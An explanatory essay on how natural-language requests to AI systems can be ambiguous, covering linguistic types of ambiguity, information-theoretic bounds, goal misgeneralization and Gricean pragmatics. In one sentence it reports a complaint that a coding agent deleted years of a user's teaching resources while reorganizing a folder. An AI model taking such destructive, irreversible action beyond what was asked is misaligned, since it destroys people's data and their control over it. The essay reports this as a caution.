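# Ambiguity in natural-language requests to AI systems: many wordings for one goal, many goals for one wording

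## One goal in many wordings, one wording for many goals

A request to an AI system is ambiguous when its words could reasonably express more than one goal and those goals call for different actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) traces the study of ambiguity back to Aristotle's work on fallacies. Ambiguity became a practical problem for computing when people began to give software instructions in ordinary language. The problem grew more serious when software began to act on those instructions by editing files, sending messages and spending money, because a misreading can now do damage before anyone notices it.

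### Goals, wordings and readings

The requester is the person who specifies a task, and the system is the AI model or agent that receives the request and acts on it. An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a file manager or a mail account. The goal, G, is what the requester wants done. It is latent, meaning that the system cannot observe it directly. The system does observe the wording, E, which is the natural-language expression the requester uses to convey the goal. A reading is one goal that a wording could reasonably express.

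The word "reasonably" excludes the many readings that grammar permits but nobody would intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds", which on one analysis means that the same person has every accident. Listeners don't consider that reading, and an AI system doesn't need to either.

Whether a reading is reasonable depends largely on context, C, which is everything besides the wording that bears on the goal, such as earlier conversation, files and shared knowledge. A customer who orders filet mignon does not say whether the meat should be cooked, but a restaurant customer expects it cooked and a butcher's customer expects it raw. Between people, a large part of context is what psychologists call common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that both sides share. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan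 and colleagues, 2024) treats communication between people and AI agents as an effort to build common ground about what the person wants and how the agent plans to achieve it. A new system starts with little common ground, so "Send it to the team" may be clear to a colleague of five years but impossible for an agent installed this morning to interpret.

Wording is only one place where a delegated task can go wrong. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, divide delegation into three steps: the person identifies a goal, the person conveys it to the agent, and the agent turns it into actions. Ambiguous wording is a problem in the second step. If a system understands a request but does the job badly, or does something else, the problem is in the third. They add that the steps do not separate cleanly in practice. One view of ambiguity relies on this, since a requester who has not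 worked out a goal can hardly convey it.

### The relation runs both ways

One goal can have many paraphrases. In the classic study of this variation, *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (1987), Furnas, Landauer and colleagues examined the words people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people favored the same term was below 0.20. A program that accepted only its designer's favorite word would therefore fail on most people's first try.

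One wording can also fit many goals. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a request, written to test OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. The imaginary requester is rushing out the door and asks the agent to "just clean up" the exported data in a folder, delete the large files that are causing lag, and push the new default configuration to whatever remains. The large files might be caches and duplicate exports, or they might be consolidated archives or account backups. The requester also never identifies the new default configuration.

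The mapping between goals and wordings is thus many-to-many, as the 2023 University of Amsterdam master's thesis *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* describes it. The two directions cause very different amounts of trouble, as the arithmetic below shows.

### Where the extra readings come from

The request "Finalize the email to the landlord" can mean to save a finished draft or to send it, and the difference matters if the requester wanted more time to think before sending. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, includes instructions with the verb "finalize". Linguists call this kind of ambiguity lexical. It is easy to spot in textbook cases such as "bat", whose senses are very different, but the senses of "finalize" are close enough that a reader can settle on one without noticing the other.

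Sentence structure can also make a request ambiguous. In "Delete the old invoices and receipts", "old" may describe only the invoices or the receipts as well. If it describes only the invoices, every receipt gets deleted, including yesterday's. Each word has only one sense here, but the grammar allows two ways of grouping them. *TRIAD* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle text, sound and images, calls this syntactic ambiguity and gives the example "I saw the man with the telescope".

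A request is ambiguous when a pronoun or description in it could refer to more than one thing. "Compare the draft with last year's report and send it to Maria" doesn't specify which document Maria should get.

Ambiguity of scope is harder to notice. "Send every customer a discount code" could mean that every customer gets a code, possibly a different one each, or that they all get the same code. Logicians write the two readings with the same symbols in a different order. The difference would matter to a shop that wanted single-use codes but got one shared code. *ABISS* (2026), a benchmark for systems that translate questions into database queries, traces ambiguities of this type to words such as "each", "every" and "all".

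A request can also be ambiguous because it leaves out information. "List top customers" does not specify whether "top" means by revenue or by number of orders, even though it has no double meaning or tangled grammar. The example comes from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which examined how AI agents failed on 33 office tasks in a simulated software company and sorted the missing information into four groups. A request may lack details of the deliverable ("Write the summary" does not specify the audience or length), a constraint such as a threshold or a budget, an input ("Use the latest dataset"), or background that an insider would have. Sometimes the missing information is who is asking. *ABISS* includes the question "What are my courses?", which a database can answer once the system knows whose courses they are.

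### Ambiguity, underspecification and vagueness

Philosophers of language would object to calling all of these ambiguous. In the strict usage described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sentence about visiting "one of my sisters" is general rather than ambiguous, because it has one clear meaning and only leaves open which sister. "List top customers" would be general in the same way, and "clean up my downloads" probably would be too. According to the encyclopedia, everyday usage is looser, and people often call a sentence ambiguous just because it leaves out a detail.

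The looser usage of "ambiguity", which covers omissions as well as double meanings, is more useful for a system that has to act, because either can lead it to delete the wrong file. Here, a wording is ambiguous if it has readings that would lead to different actions. Underspecification is ambiguity that arises because the wording leaves out information needed to determine the goal.

A vague word has borderline cases. In "Delete the large files", a two-hour video is large and a shopping list is not, but some files in between are neither clearly large nor clearly not. "Large" has one meaning with no sharp boundary, rather than two separate meanings. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) gives "tall" and "red" as examples of such words. The linguistic distinction is sound, but a system must still choose a cutoff to carry out the request, and a cutoff at 100 megabytes deletes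 different files from a cutoff at one gigabyte. When the system has to act, a vague word therefore has a whole range of readings.

Other authors draw these lines in other places:

- Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, make underspecification the wider class. Every ambiguous sentence is underspecified, they argue, because some outside information would settle it, but a sentence like "Don't spend too much" is underspecified without being ambiguous.
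- Pu and colleagues treat the two as separate types. An ambiguous request allows several complete answers, while an underspecified one has no solution until someone supplies the missing piece.
- *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents, also separates them, and builds both from one task. The full request asks for the number of lines in a file. The "ambiguous" version asks for a suitable summary of the file, and the "missing" version points to the file without naming anything to produce.
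- *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for conversations of several turns, has five categories, among them the ambiguity that a requester adds by answering a question vaguely or contradictorily.

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) departs further from the rest by making ambiguity depend on the model. It distinguishes the valid answers that exist from those a particular model can produce, and finds that larger, more capable models tend to cover more of the valid answers. A weak system may therefore treat a request as clear only because it can produce only one interpretation of it. This is a useful warning about how to interpret a system's confidence, but it seems odd to conclude that the request itself was clear, since the requester may well have meant the interpretation the system missed.

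These disagreements are mostly about labels, but they affect how to interpret the evidence, because two benchmarks that both report a score for handling "ambiguity" may have tested different things.

### A downloads folder, in bits

A small example lets us measure the relation between goals and wordings in both directions. Suppose people who ask a system to deal with their downloads folder have one of three goals: (A) delete files older than a month, (B) sort the files into subfolders, or (C) remove duplicates. In the system's experience with many requesters, B is the goal half the time, and A and C are each the goal a quarter of the time. These probabilities are the prior, meaning the probability of each goal before the system receives a request.

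Whatever the goal, the requester says "clean up my downloads" with probability 1/2. Otherwise the requester uses a wording that fits only their own goal. Multiplying each prior by 1/2 gives the probability of every combination:

| Goal | Says "clean up my downloads" | Uses an exact wording | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete files older than a month | 1/8 | 1/8 ("delete downloads over a month old") | 1/4 |
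| B: sort files into subfolders | 1/4 | 1/4 ("sort my downloads into subfolders") | 1/2 |
| C: remove duplicates | 1/8 | 1/8 ("remove duplicate downloads") | 1/4 |
| All goals | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) introduced entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in such cases. Here it equals the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the goal, if the questions are chosen well. Before the requester speaks, the best first question is "Do you want the files sorted?" Half the time the answer is yes, and no more questions are needed. Otherwise a second question, "Do you want old files deleted?", separates A from C. The average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5 questions, so the entropy of the goal, H(G), is 1.5 bits.

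The general formula gives each goal a surprise of log₂(1/p), where p is its probability, and averages the surprises. Goals A and C have a surprise of 2 bits each and B has 1 bit, so H(G) = ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5. (The match with the guessing game is exact because the probabilities are halves and quarters. With other numbers the best questioner may need slightly more questions than the entropy.)

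Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one thing once another is known. H(E|G) is the uncertainty about the wording once the goal is known, so it measures how much the wording of a single goal varies. When each goal has two equally likely wordings, H(E|G) = 1 bit, the same uncertainty as a coin toss.

Conversely, H(G|E) is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the goal once the system has the wording. After an exact wording, no uncertainty remains. After "clean up my downloads", the system has to compute the posterior, the probabilities of the goals given the words. For goal A this is 1/8 divided by 1/2, or 1/4, which is equal to its prior. The posteriors for B and C also equal their priors, so the system has learned nothing about which of the three goals the user has, and the full 1.5 bits remain. Averaged over both cases, H(G|E) = ½ × 1.5 + ½ ×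 0 = 0.75 bits.

Hearing the wording therefore reduces the uncertainty about the goal from 1.5 bits to 0.75 on average. The difference, also 0.75 bits, is the mutual information between wording and goal. Starting from the wording gives the same figure. The four wordings have probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/8, so their entropy is 1.75 bits. Subtracting the 1 bit of free choice among paraphrases leaves 0.75 bits.

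Having several wordings for one goal does not by itself make the goal harder for an ideal listener to identify. Suppose that requesters who use an exact wording choose between two with equal probability, such as "remove duplicate downloads" and "delete the extra copies in downloads" for goal C. H(E|G) rises from 1 bit to 1.5, but H(G|E) stays at 0.75 because each exact wording is still used for only one goal. The remaining 0.75 bits of uncertainty come entirely from the wording that the three goals share.

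The average of 0.75 bits also doesn't describe any actual request, because each request leaves either no uncertainty or 1.5 bits. Context can change the 1.5 bits. If the requester has just complained about a full disk, and that complaint rules out sorting, then A and C each have probability 1/2 and the shared wording leaves 1 bit. The choice of words can also be evidence of the goal, if people with one goal use the shared wording more often than people with another. Pragmatic inference, working out what a speaker meant from what they chose to say, uses this kind of evidence.

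Bits don't measure harm, however. If a system responds to "clean up my downloads" by sorting the files, the most likely goal, it is wrong half the time, and the requester then ends up with some unwanted subfolders. A system that wrongly picks A deletes files the requester wanted to keep. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle file systems, lists a complaint that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted years of teaching resources while reorganizing a folder, instead of archiving the files it could not categorize.

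The five main views of ambiguity in requests differ over the missing 0.75 bits. They disagree about whether leaving out this information is a loss or just saves the requester effort, since a good listener can fill it in from context. If someone has to supply it, they disagree about whether the requester should write more or the system should ask a clarifying question before it acts. They also differ on whether ordinary language can ever fix a goal exactly or whether that takes a formal language, in which each expression has exactly one meaning. Finally, they differ on whether the requester has a settled goal in the first place, as the arithmetic assumes.

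## First view: wording loses information about the goal

On the first view, a request carries only part of the information in the requester's goal. The requester has a detailed goal but describes it in a few words, and the system receives only those words. The system has to get any missing detail from another source or guess it.

In the downloads example, a system's best response to "clean up my downloads" is to sort the files. It always succeeds on the exact wordings, which brings its overall success rate to three in four. A smarter model would do no better, because people with different goals typed the same words.

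The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, generalizes this point. If a system learns about the goal G only through the wording E, nothing it does with the wording can increase its information about the goal. Formally, I(G;Z) ≤ I(G;E), where I is mutual information and Z is the system's internal representation of the wording. Longer reasoning can still help, since a system may fail to use everything the words contain, but it can't recover a distinction the requester never expressed. This is the best argument for the first view because it holds for every possible system, however capable.

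### Notions, expressions and compression

The Amsterdam thesis on natural-language interfaces models this loss. A requester who wants a system to perform a task could in principle give it the complete sequence of situations and actions involved in doing the task properly. But requesters rarely know that sequence and mostly care about the outcome, so they give a higher-level description, which the system uses to choose its actions.

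What the requester has in mind is a latent "notion", N, and the description is an "expression", N_L, where L is the language. These correspond to the goal and the wording. The language doesn't have to be a human one. Demonstrations count as expressions, and so do reward functions, the rules that give an agent a numerical score for what it does. (Reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn high scores.)

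The thesis describes two ways in which an expression can compress a notion. Intrinsic compression comes from the limits of the language. In a language with no way to express negation, for example, nobody could ask for the absence of something. Extrinsic compression comes from the speaker, who chooses a less precise expression than the language allows. For example, people say "go to the block" and leave out when to breathe and which muscles lift the right thigh.

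Compression causes trouble when one wording covers several goals that call for different actions. "Clean up my downloads" could mean deleting files, sorting them or removing duplicates. English can distinguish these goals, so the compression is extrinsic, meaning that it comes from the user's choice of words and not from a limit of the language. Adding "by revenue" would likewise clarify "List top customers." Adding detail in the same language fixes extrinsic compression, whereas intrinsic compression requires a different language.

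The thesis also predicts that, for the same engineering effort, a reward function will lose more of the notion than an English instruction. One reason it gives is that a reward is a single number, whereas a sentence can combine words for several aspects of a task. The other is that people are used to explaining tasks in words and find many tasks awkward to score.

The argument from single numbers is weak. A score is a single number, but the function that produces the scores can be as detailed as its designer likes, and it can express some things, such as an exact trade-off between speed and fuel, more precisely than most English sentences. The argument from effort is much better. Anyone can ask for a tidy downloads folder in a few seconds, but a reward function that scores tidy folders above untidy ones would take a long time to write and would probably still be wrong.

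### How to measure the loss

The thesis expresses compression as an inequality between entropies, H(N_L) ≤ H(N), which means that an expression has at most as much entropy as the notion behind it. The inequality fails in the downloads example, where the wording has 1.75 bits of entropy and the goal has only 1.5, even though the wording loses information about the goal.

The inequality does hold when each goal has just one wording. Suppose everyone who wants sorting says "sort my downloads" and everyone else says "clean up my downloads". The two wordings are equally likely, so H(E) is 1 bit, 0.5 bits below H(G). On average, the system lacks that half bit of information about the goal. Half of the requests are "clean up my downloads", which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the user wants to delete old files or remove duplicates.

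Once people can choose among paraphrases, the entropy of the wording has two parts:

H(E) = I(G;E) + H(E|G)

The mutual information I(G;E) measures how much the wording reveals about the goal, and it cannot exceed H(G). The other term, H(E|G), measures how much the phrasing varies for a given goal, and H(G) does not limit it. A requester who picked at random from a thousand stock phrases would produce almost 10 bits of entropy while revealing nothing about the goal.

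The thesis describes the mapping as many-to-many, so its inequality doesn't fit its own model. Measuring the loss by H(G|E) instead fixes this. The comparison between rewards and English needs the same fix, because a higher entropy for English might only mean that English has more ways to say the same thing. The comparison should test whether a listener is less uncertain about the goal after an English request than after a reward function. The first view still holds, since the downloads requests are still missing 0.75 bits of information about the goal.

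### Goal misgeneralization

The practical aim of the thesis was to prevent goal misgeneralization, in which a system that has learned to pursue one goal in training stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal. The thesis defines this as an agent given goal 1 scoring higher on a measure of goal 2 than on the same measure of goal 1. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first explicit demonstrations. A typical case would be an agent that still avoids obstacles skillfully but goes to the wrong place. Earlier research had mostly examined agents that failed to do anything sensible in new surroundings.

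The thesis attributes the problem to causal confusion, in which a learner mistakes something that merely accompanies the goal for the goal itself. This is most likely when the accompanying thing is easier to learn. Because a coarse specification fits both the goal and what accompanies it, the thesis proposes specifying tasks more fully in natural language. It also considers two alternatives, running interventions that reveal the true causes or varying the training situations until the misleading correlation breaks. It objects to varying the situations because designers often don't know which correlation to break.

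*Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022) is a problem for this proposal. In one of its experiments, an agent had to visit several spheres in the correct order. During training, it learned to follow an expert that did so. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed that too and accumulated negative reward. DeepMind (2022) notes in a summary of the work that the agent did this even though it could observe the negative reward.

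The specification here was correct. The reward function penalized the wrong order both during and after training, so anyone who read it would have known what the designers wanted. But the agent received only scores, not the function itself, and in the situations it encountered, "visit the spheres in the correct order" and "follow the red agent" earned the same score.

A defender of the first view could answer that the whole training experience was the message, and that it was ambiguous. A reward function that distinguishes two goals in principle doesn't help a learner that never meets a case where they differ. This seems right for the spheres and for DeepMind's example with Gopher, one of its language models. The researchers gave Gopher ten worked examples in which it had to evaluate an expression such as x + y − 3 by first asking for the two unknown values. When they then gave it an expression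 with no unknowns, it still asked a question, such as "What's 6?" The ten examples fit both "ask about whatever is unknown" and "always ask something first". One example without unknowns would have distinguished the two goals.

The answer also applies to Monster Gridworld, a simple game in *Goal Misgeneralization*. The agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters, but it keeps collecting shields after the monsters are gone. It trained on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, so it rarely met a situation where shields were useless. Agents trained on longer episodes did not have this problem.

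But these learners lacked experience of situations that separate the two goals, and a fuller description of the goal would not necessarily have made up for that. An English instruction only works if the system has learned what the words refer to. Suppose the sphere agent had also received the sentence "visit the spheres in the correct order" in every training episode, always with the expert present. It could have learned to treat those words as an instruction to follow the expert. The sentence would be clear to any human reader, for whom H(G|E) would be zero, but the agent would still go to the wrong sphere.

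Later attempted remedies have mostly added information outside the original instruction. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, have a language model study an agent during training and identify scenarios in which it might fail. They then put the agent in those scenarios and use the language model's preferences about its behavior to learn a better reward. Trinh, Plaut and colleagues, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), let an agent ask for help when it is uncertain. They conclude that this mostly works, although their current methods have substantial weaknesses.

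### Task aliasing and the pain scale

Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, develop the first view into a theorem about language models. They divide a model into a prompt interpreter, which turns the prompt into an internal representation of what the requester wants, and a base solver, which carries out the task. They don't claim that real models contain these two parts, but the division lets them assume an excellent solver and work out what can still go wrong.

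The solver never sees the goal. It gets only the information that remains after the requester chooses the words and the interpreter processes them, which might include shortening a long prompt or rewriting it under a safety policy. When two different tasks reach the solver as the same representation, Mguni and colleagues call this task aliasing. "Clean up my downloads" aliases three tasks before the system has done anything. Aliasing can also happen inside the system, for instance if the interpreter cuts off "but keep the tax files" at the end of a long prompt. A better model could keep that instruction, but it couldn't fix the aliasing in "clean up my downloads".

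Paraphrases cause no aliasing in this framework, as long as every phrasing leads the interpreter to the right task.

The main example is a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. The true severity, θ, is a number between 0 and 1. Each report covers a range of width 0.1, so patients at 0.71 and 0.79 both say "8". The right intensity of treatment varies around θ in a bell curve with variance σ², because of unpredictable biological differences. An ideal system would forecast exactly that bell curve.

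Mguni and colleagues measure the system's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when a forecast matches the true probabilities and grows as the two move apart. For two bell curves with the same variance, one centered on the true severity θ and the other on the system's estimate μ, the divergence is

(θ − μ)² / 2σ²

The best estimate after hearing "8" is the middle of the range, 0.75. If all severities within the range are equally likely, the squared error averages 0.1²/12, or 1/1200. Dividing by 2σ² gives an average loss of 1/(2400σ²). Neither more patient records nor a larger model would lower this loss, because the two patients gave the same answer.

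The size of the floor depends on σ. If σ is 0.1, unpredictable variation is as wide as one step on the scale, and the floor is only about 0.04 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit, worth about 1.44 bits). If σ is 0.01, treatment has to match severity closely, and the formula gives about 4.2 nats.

But the formula assumes that the system forecasts with the same narrow spread it would use if given the exact severity. If the system instead uses a wider bell curve to account for the coarse report, the average loss at σ = 0.01 falls to about 1.1 nats. Much of the 4.2 nats therefore came from overconfidence, though some loss is unavoidable.

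The floor also comes from the ten-point scale, not from language in general. A scale with a hundred points would lower it by a factor of a hundred. Patients can also describe where it hurts and whether they can climb stairs. Mguni and colleagues point out that even if a patient adds photographs, the system must compress everything into a finite internal representation, so it could still represent different severities identically. But this is true of any finite device that measures a continuous quantity, including a thermometer.

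### The error-floor theorem

The general theorem concerns a set of K tasks and makes three assumptions:

- The tasks in the set are equally likely, and together they have probability α among everything people request.
- No single response serves two of the tasks well. For any two of them, the average loss from one shared response is at least δ.
- The representation that reaches the solver carries at most B bits of information about which task the requester wants.

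Mguni and colleagues prove that the average loss is then at least

αδ × [1 − (B + 1) / log₂K]

whenever the bracket is positive. Otherwise the floor is zero.

The proof treats the system's response as a guess that the task is the one the response fits best. If the guess is wrong, the response fits some other task at least as well as the right one, so by the second assumption the loss is at least δ. By Fano's inequality, another standard result in information theory, a guess based on B bits of information about K equally likely options is wrong with probability at least 1 − (B + 1)/log₂K. Multiplying this minimum probability by δ and α gives the floor.

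With 1,024 equally likely tasks, identifying one takes 10 bits. If requests carry only 6 bits about the task, the system picks the wrong one at least 30 percent of the time, since 1 − (6 + 1)/10 = 0.3. This minimum doesn't depend on the amount of training data. A larger model can lower it only by preserving more of what the requester wrote, and no model can get more information about the task than the wording and any other material it has contain.

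The bound is very loose for small sets of tasks. With three tasks, the bracket is positive only if B is below about 0.58 bits, and the downloads requests carry 0.75 bits. A channel of 0.75 bits would therefore give a floor of zero even if the three goals were equally likely, as the theorem requires. Yet the best possible system in the original example is wrong a quarter of the time, so a request can be unclear even when the theorem gives a floor of zero.

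Mguni and colleagues compare the situation to "cheap talk", an economic model in which one party sends costless, non-binding messages to another. In that model, speakers are vague because their interests conflict with the listener's and they want to hide something. Someone who wants a tidy folder has nothing to hide, so the comparison explains little about ordinary requests. The theorem doesn't depend on it.

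They also prove that a loss can remain when the system knows exactly what the requester wants but a safety rule forbids the ideal output. Their example is a medical system that is not allowed to state a high probability of an emergency. Better wording would not help there, because the system already understood the request.

### When the floor matters in practice

The theorem covers the case where B is small. Mguni and colleagues don't measure B for any real model or group of requesters, and there is good reason to think English allows a large one. A paragraph that specifies twenty independent yes-or-no details can pick out one goal from over a million. Few people asking for help with a folder have a goal too complex to express in English.

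B stays small mostly because people don't write that paragraph. A result from Mguni and colleagues fits this explanation. They model a requester who wants good results but is penalized for departing from familiar prompts, and they show that such a requester's prompts carry a limited amount of information about the task. This is extrinsic compression in different notation. It suggests that the floor depends more on how much effort people are willing to make than on the limits of language.

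Mguni and colleagues point out that a longer prompt helps only if it adds information about the task. A requester could paste in forty pages of sales reports without revealing whether "top customers" means by revenue or by number of orders. Mguni and colleagues recommend richer ways of communicating, interpreters that preserve more of the meaning, and interaction with feedback.

If the system asks a yes-or-no question, the answer can supply up to one more bit, so one or two questions are enough to settle "clean up my downloads". The theorem still applies to the whole conversation, but with a larger B, so we can infer little from the floor for single messages about a system that can continue the exchange. Earlier conversations and files can also raise B without extra effort from the requester, and the second view builds on this.

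The least realistic assumption is that all tasks are equally likely. Suppose a request could express 1,024 goals, but 99 percent of the people who use it have the same one, and the other 1,023 goals share the remaining 1 percent equally. A system that always assumes the common goal will be right 99 percent of the time, even if the wording gives no information about which goal a person has. If we apply the theorem to the rare goals alone, α is 0.01 and the floor is at most 0.009δ.

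A floor that low is negligible for most purposes, but it is an average over everyone who makes the request. The losses all fall on people with unusual goals, who get the wrong result every time unless they say more. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the wrong result is. Someone who wanted a different sorting scheme can ask again, but if the folder held the only copy of a file, its owner may not be able to get it back.

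## Second view: ambiguity is efficient because listeners infer what was meant

On the second view, a short request is usually a sensible way to save effort, because the requester leaves out whatever a good listener can work out from the situation. People who hold this view can accept all of the first view's arithmetic, but they object that it measures only the words, when people always interpret words in context.

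### Cooperative speakers and implied meaning

A driver standing beside a stalled car says, "I am out of petrol." A passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The reply doesn't state that the garage is open or has petrol to sell, but it would be pointless if the passer-by thought otherwise, so the driver can infer both. The philosopher Grice (1975) uses this exchange in *Logic and Conversation* to explain implicature, his term for what a speaker conveys without saying it.

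The inference depends on the driver assuming that the passer-by is cooperating. Grice's cooperative principle is that people contribute what the shared purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He divides this into maxims: give as much information as necessary but no more (Quantity), say only what you believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner). He thought similar expectations apply to cooperation without words. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

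Requests work the same way. A requester who types "My downloads folder has five copies of everything" has only reported a fact, but would have little reason to tell a file assistant this unless they wanted the extra copies gone. According to Grice, a listener works out an implicature from the ordinary meaning of the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle, the context, background knowledge, and the fact or assumption that both sides have all this and know that they do. A new AI agent often lacks this shared knowledge.

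An implicature is also easy to cancel. The requester could add "but don't touch them yet" without contradicting the original request. So a system that deletes the copies is acting on something the requester never said, and the requester can fairly point this out.

One of Grice's maxims of Manner is "Avoid ambiguity", which seems to count against the second view. Wasow points out in *Ambiguity Avoidance is Overrated* that speakers break this maxim all the time, for no apparent communicative purpose. Grice discusses only deliberate ambiguity, such as a poet's double meaning, so he doesn't explain why ordinary speech is full of accidental ambiguity.

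### Why an efficient code looks ambiguous

The linguist Noam Chomsky took ambiguity as a sign that language is not well designed for communication. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, reply that this is "exactly backwards". Their main argument has five steps:

1. Without any context, a listener has some uncertainty about what a speaker means. Call it H(M), where M is the meaning. "Run" could mean a jog, a score in baseball or a hole in a pair of tights.
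2. Context usually provides information about the meaning. If the speaker is watching baseball, one sense of "run" becomes much more likely. The average uncertainty once the context is known, H(M|C), is therefore lower than H(M).
3. An efficient code leaves out information that the listener already has, so it conveys only H(M|C) bits.
4. By one of Shannon's theorems, nobody can resolve H(M) bits of uncertainty with fewer than H(M) bits without risking error.
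5. Anyone who examines the efficient code without its context will therefore find it ambiguous.

Suppose a system that tidies downloads folders can see how full the disk is. People with plenty of space always want their files sorted, and people with a full disk want either old files or duplicates deleted, equally often. The goal has 1.5 bits of uncertainty, as before, but knowing the state of the disk removes 1 bit of it. People with plenty of space can type "clean up my downloads" and get the right result every time, so they don't need to type the longer "sort my downloads into subfolders".

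Piantadosi and colleagues don't claim that all ambiguity is useful. Someone with a full disk who types "clean up my downloads" leaves out something the context doesn't supply. The argument also requires speaker and listener to have very similar expectations and to be equally good at using the context.

A second argument is that ambiguity saves speakers effort. Suppose two meanings rarely occur in the same context, and one has a short name while the other has a long one. People can use the short name for both with little risk of confusion, which saves effort whenever they mean the second thing. The NATO phonetic alphabet does the opposite, trading ease for clarity. "Bravo" takes longer to say than "B", but a pilot on a bad radio line is less likely to mishear it.

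Both arguments assume that listeners can resolve ambiguity with little effort. Piantadosi and colleagues quote the linguist Stephen Levinson: "inference is cheap, articulation expensive". This seems even more true of requests to AI systems, which can read a whole folder in the time it takes a person to type another sentence, though the inference also has to be right.

### Short, common words have more meanings

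If people reuse words because they are easy, then easier words should have more meanings. Piantadosi and colleagues tested this in English, German and Dutch, measuring ease by a word's length, its frequency, and how typical its sequence of sounds is for its language.

They first counted homophones, words that sound alike but differ in meaning, among about 650,000 spoken forms. In all three languages, shorter and more frequent forms had more meanings. Forms with typical sounds also had more meanings in German and Dutch, but English showed a weak trend in the other direction. Next they counted the dictionary senses of about 25,000 English nouns, verbs and adjectives, and found that shorter, more frequent and more typical-sounding words had more senses. Finally, they tested whether easier syllables appear in more words. This mostly held, except that longer German syllables appeared in more words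 than shorter ones.

The frequency result is the hardest to interpret, because a word with many meanings will be used more often anyway. Piantadosi and colleagues answer that this would make frequency proportional to the number of meanings, which is not the relation they found. They also controlled for each measure when testing the others, so frequency alone doesn't explain the length result.

These results support the argument from ease but don't test the five-step argument, which predicts only that ambiguity exists. They also concern vocabulary, which communities have shaped over centuries, whereas a person who types "clean up my downloads" has just made up that request and may have misjudged what the system knows.

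There is some evidence that speakers misjudge what listeners can infer. Piantadosi and colleagues discuss an experiment by Ferreira, Slevc and Rogers (2005) in which people described objects to a listener. They said "small bat" when a larger bat was also present, but were much less likely to say "baseball bat" when the other bat was an animal. Piantadosi and colleagues take this to mean that ambiguity rarely causes enough trouble to be worth avoiding. But "bat" was ambiguous when both kinds were present, and the speakers often used it anyway.

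In *Language is only used for communication*, Svenonius objects that Piantadosi and colleagues misunderstood Chomsky, who uses "language" to mean a biological capacity for structured symbolic computation. They may have, but a short request can save effort regardless of why that capacity evolved.

Howe and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility of Unambiguous Communication as a Source of Failure in AI Systems*, see ambiguity as an obstacle to communication and a danger in AI systems. They model a conversation as a chain that moves at random between an ambiguous state and an unambiguous one. As long as each new utterance has some chance of introducing an ambiguity, an endless conversation is certain to contain one. This is true, but Piantadosi and colleagues would expect it too. In this model the conversation is also certain to return to the unambiguous state, so the proof doesn't show that ambiguity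 does lasting harm. Their example "Eliminate the target with a bomb" is more worrying, because the bomb may be the weapon or something the target is carrying, and a wrong guess would be irreversible.

Piantadosi and colleagues treat miscommunication as rare enough to ignore. That approximation is reasonable for conversation between people, who can usually correct a misunderstanding in the next sentence, but less so for an agent that deletes files. Piantadosi told MIT News in 2012 that ambiguity poses immense challenges for developers of language software.

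### What context does to the channel bound

The first view's limit, I(G;Z) ≤ I(G;E), counts only the wording. If the system also has context, the limit becomes

I(G;Z) ≤ I(G;E,C)

and the uncertainty that remains is H(G|E,C). On average this is never more than H(G|E), and it is less whenever the context adds something that the words leave out.

In the downloads example, H(G|E) was 0.75 bits. If the system can also check how full the disk is, a request to "clean up my downloads" leaves no uncertainty about the goal when there is plenty of space and 1 bit when the disk is full. That averages 0.5 bits, and since only half of requests use the shared wording, H(G|E,C) is 0.25 bits. The best possible success rate rises from three in four to seven in eight without users typing anything more.

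The error-floor theorem still holds, but its information limit has to include context as well as wording. In the earlier case of 1,024 tasks and 6 bits from the wording, 2 more bits from files and past conversations would lower the minimum error rate from 30 percent to 10 percent, and 3 bits instead of 2 would lower it to zero.

However, C has to be the context that the system has, and requesters write with their own context in mind. A person who has spent all morning cleaning up duplicates may find "do the same for downloads" clear, but for a system that saw none of that work, H(G|E,C) is no lower than H(G|E).

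### The Rational Speech Acts model

Grice described how listeners reason but gave no way to calculate what they will conclude. Frank and Goodman (2012) supplied one in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, and later authors developed it into the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model. In one example, a speaker uses the single word "blue" to refer to one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The word literally fits both blue objects. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object, while a speaker who meant the blue square had no more precise word, since "square" also fits two. The listener should therefore lean toward the blue square. If all three objects are equally likely beforehand, the model gives the blue square a probability of 0.6.

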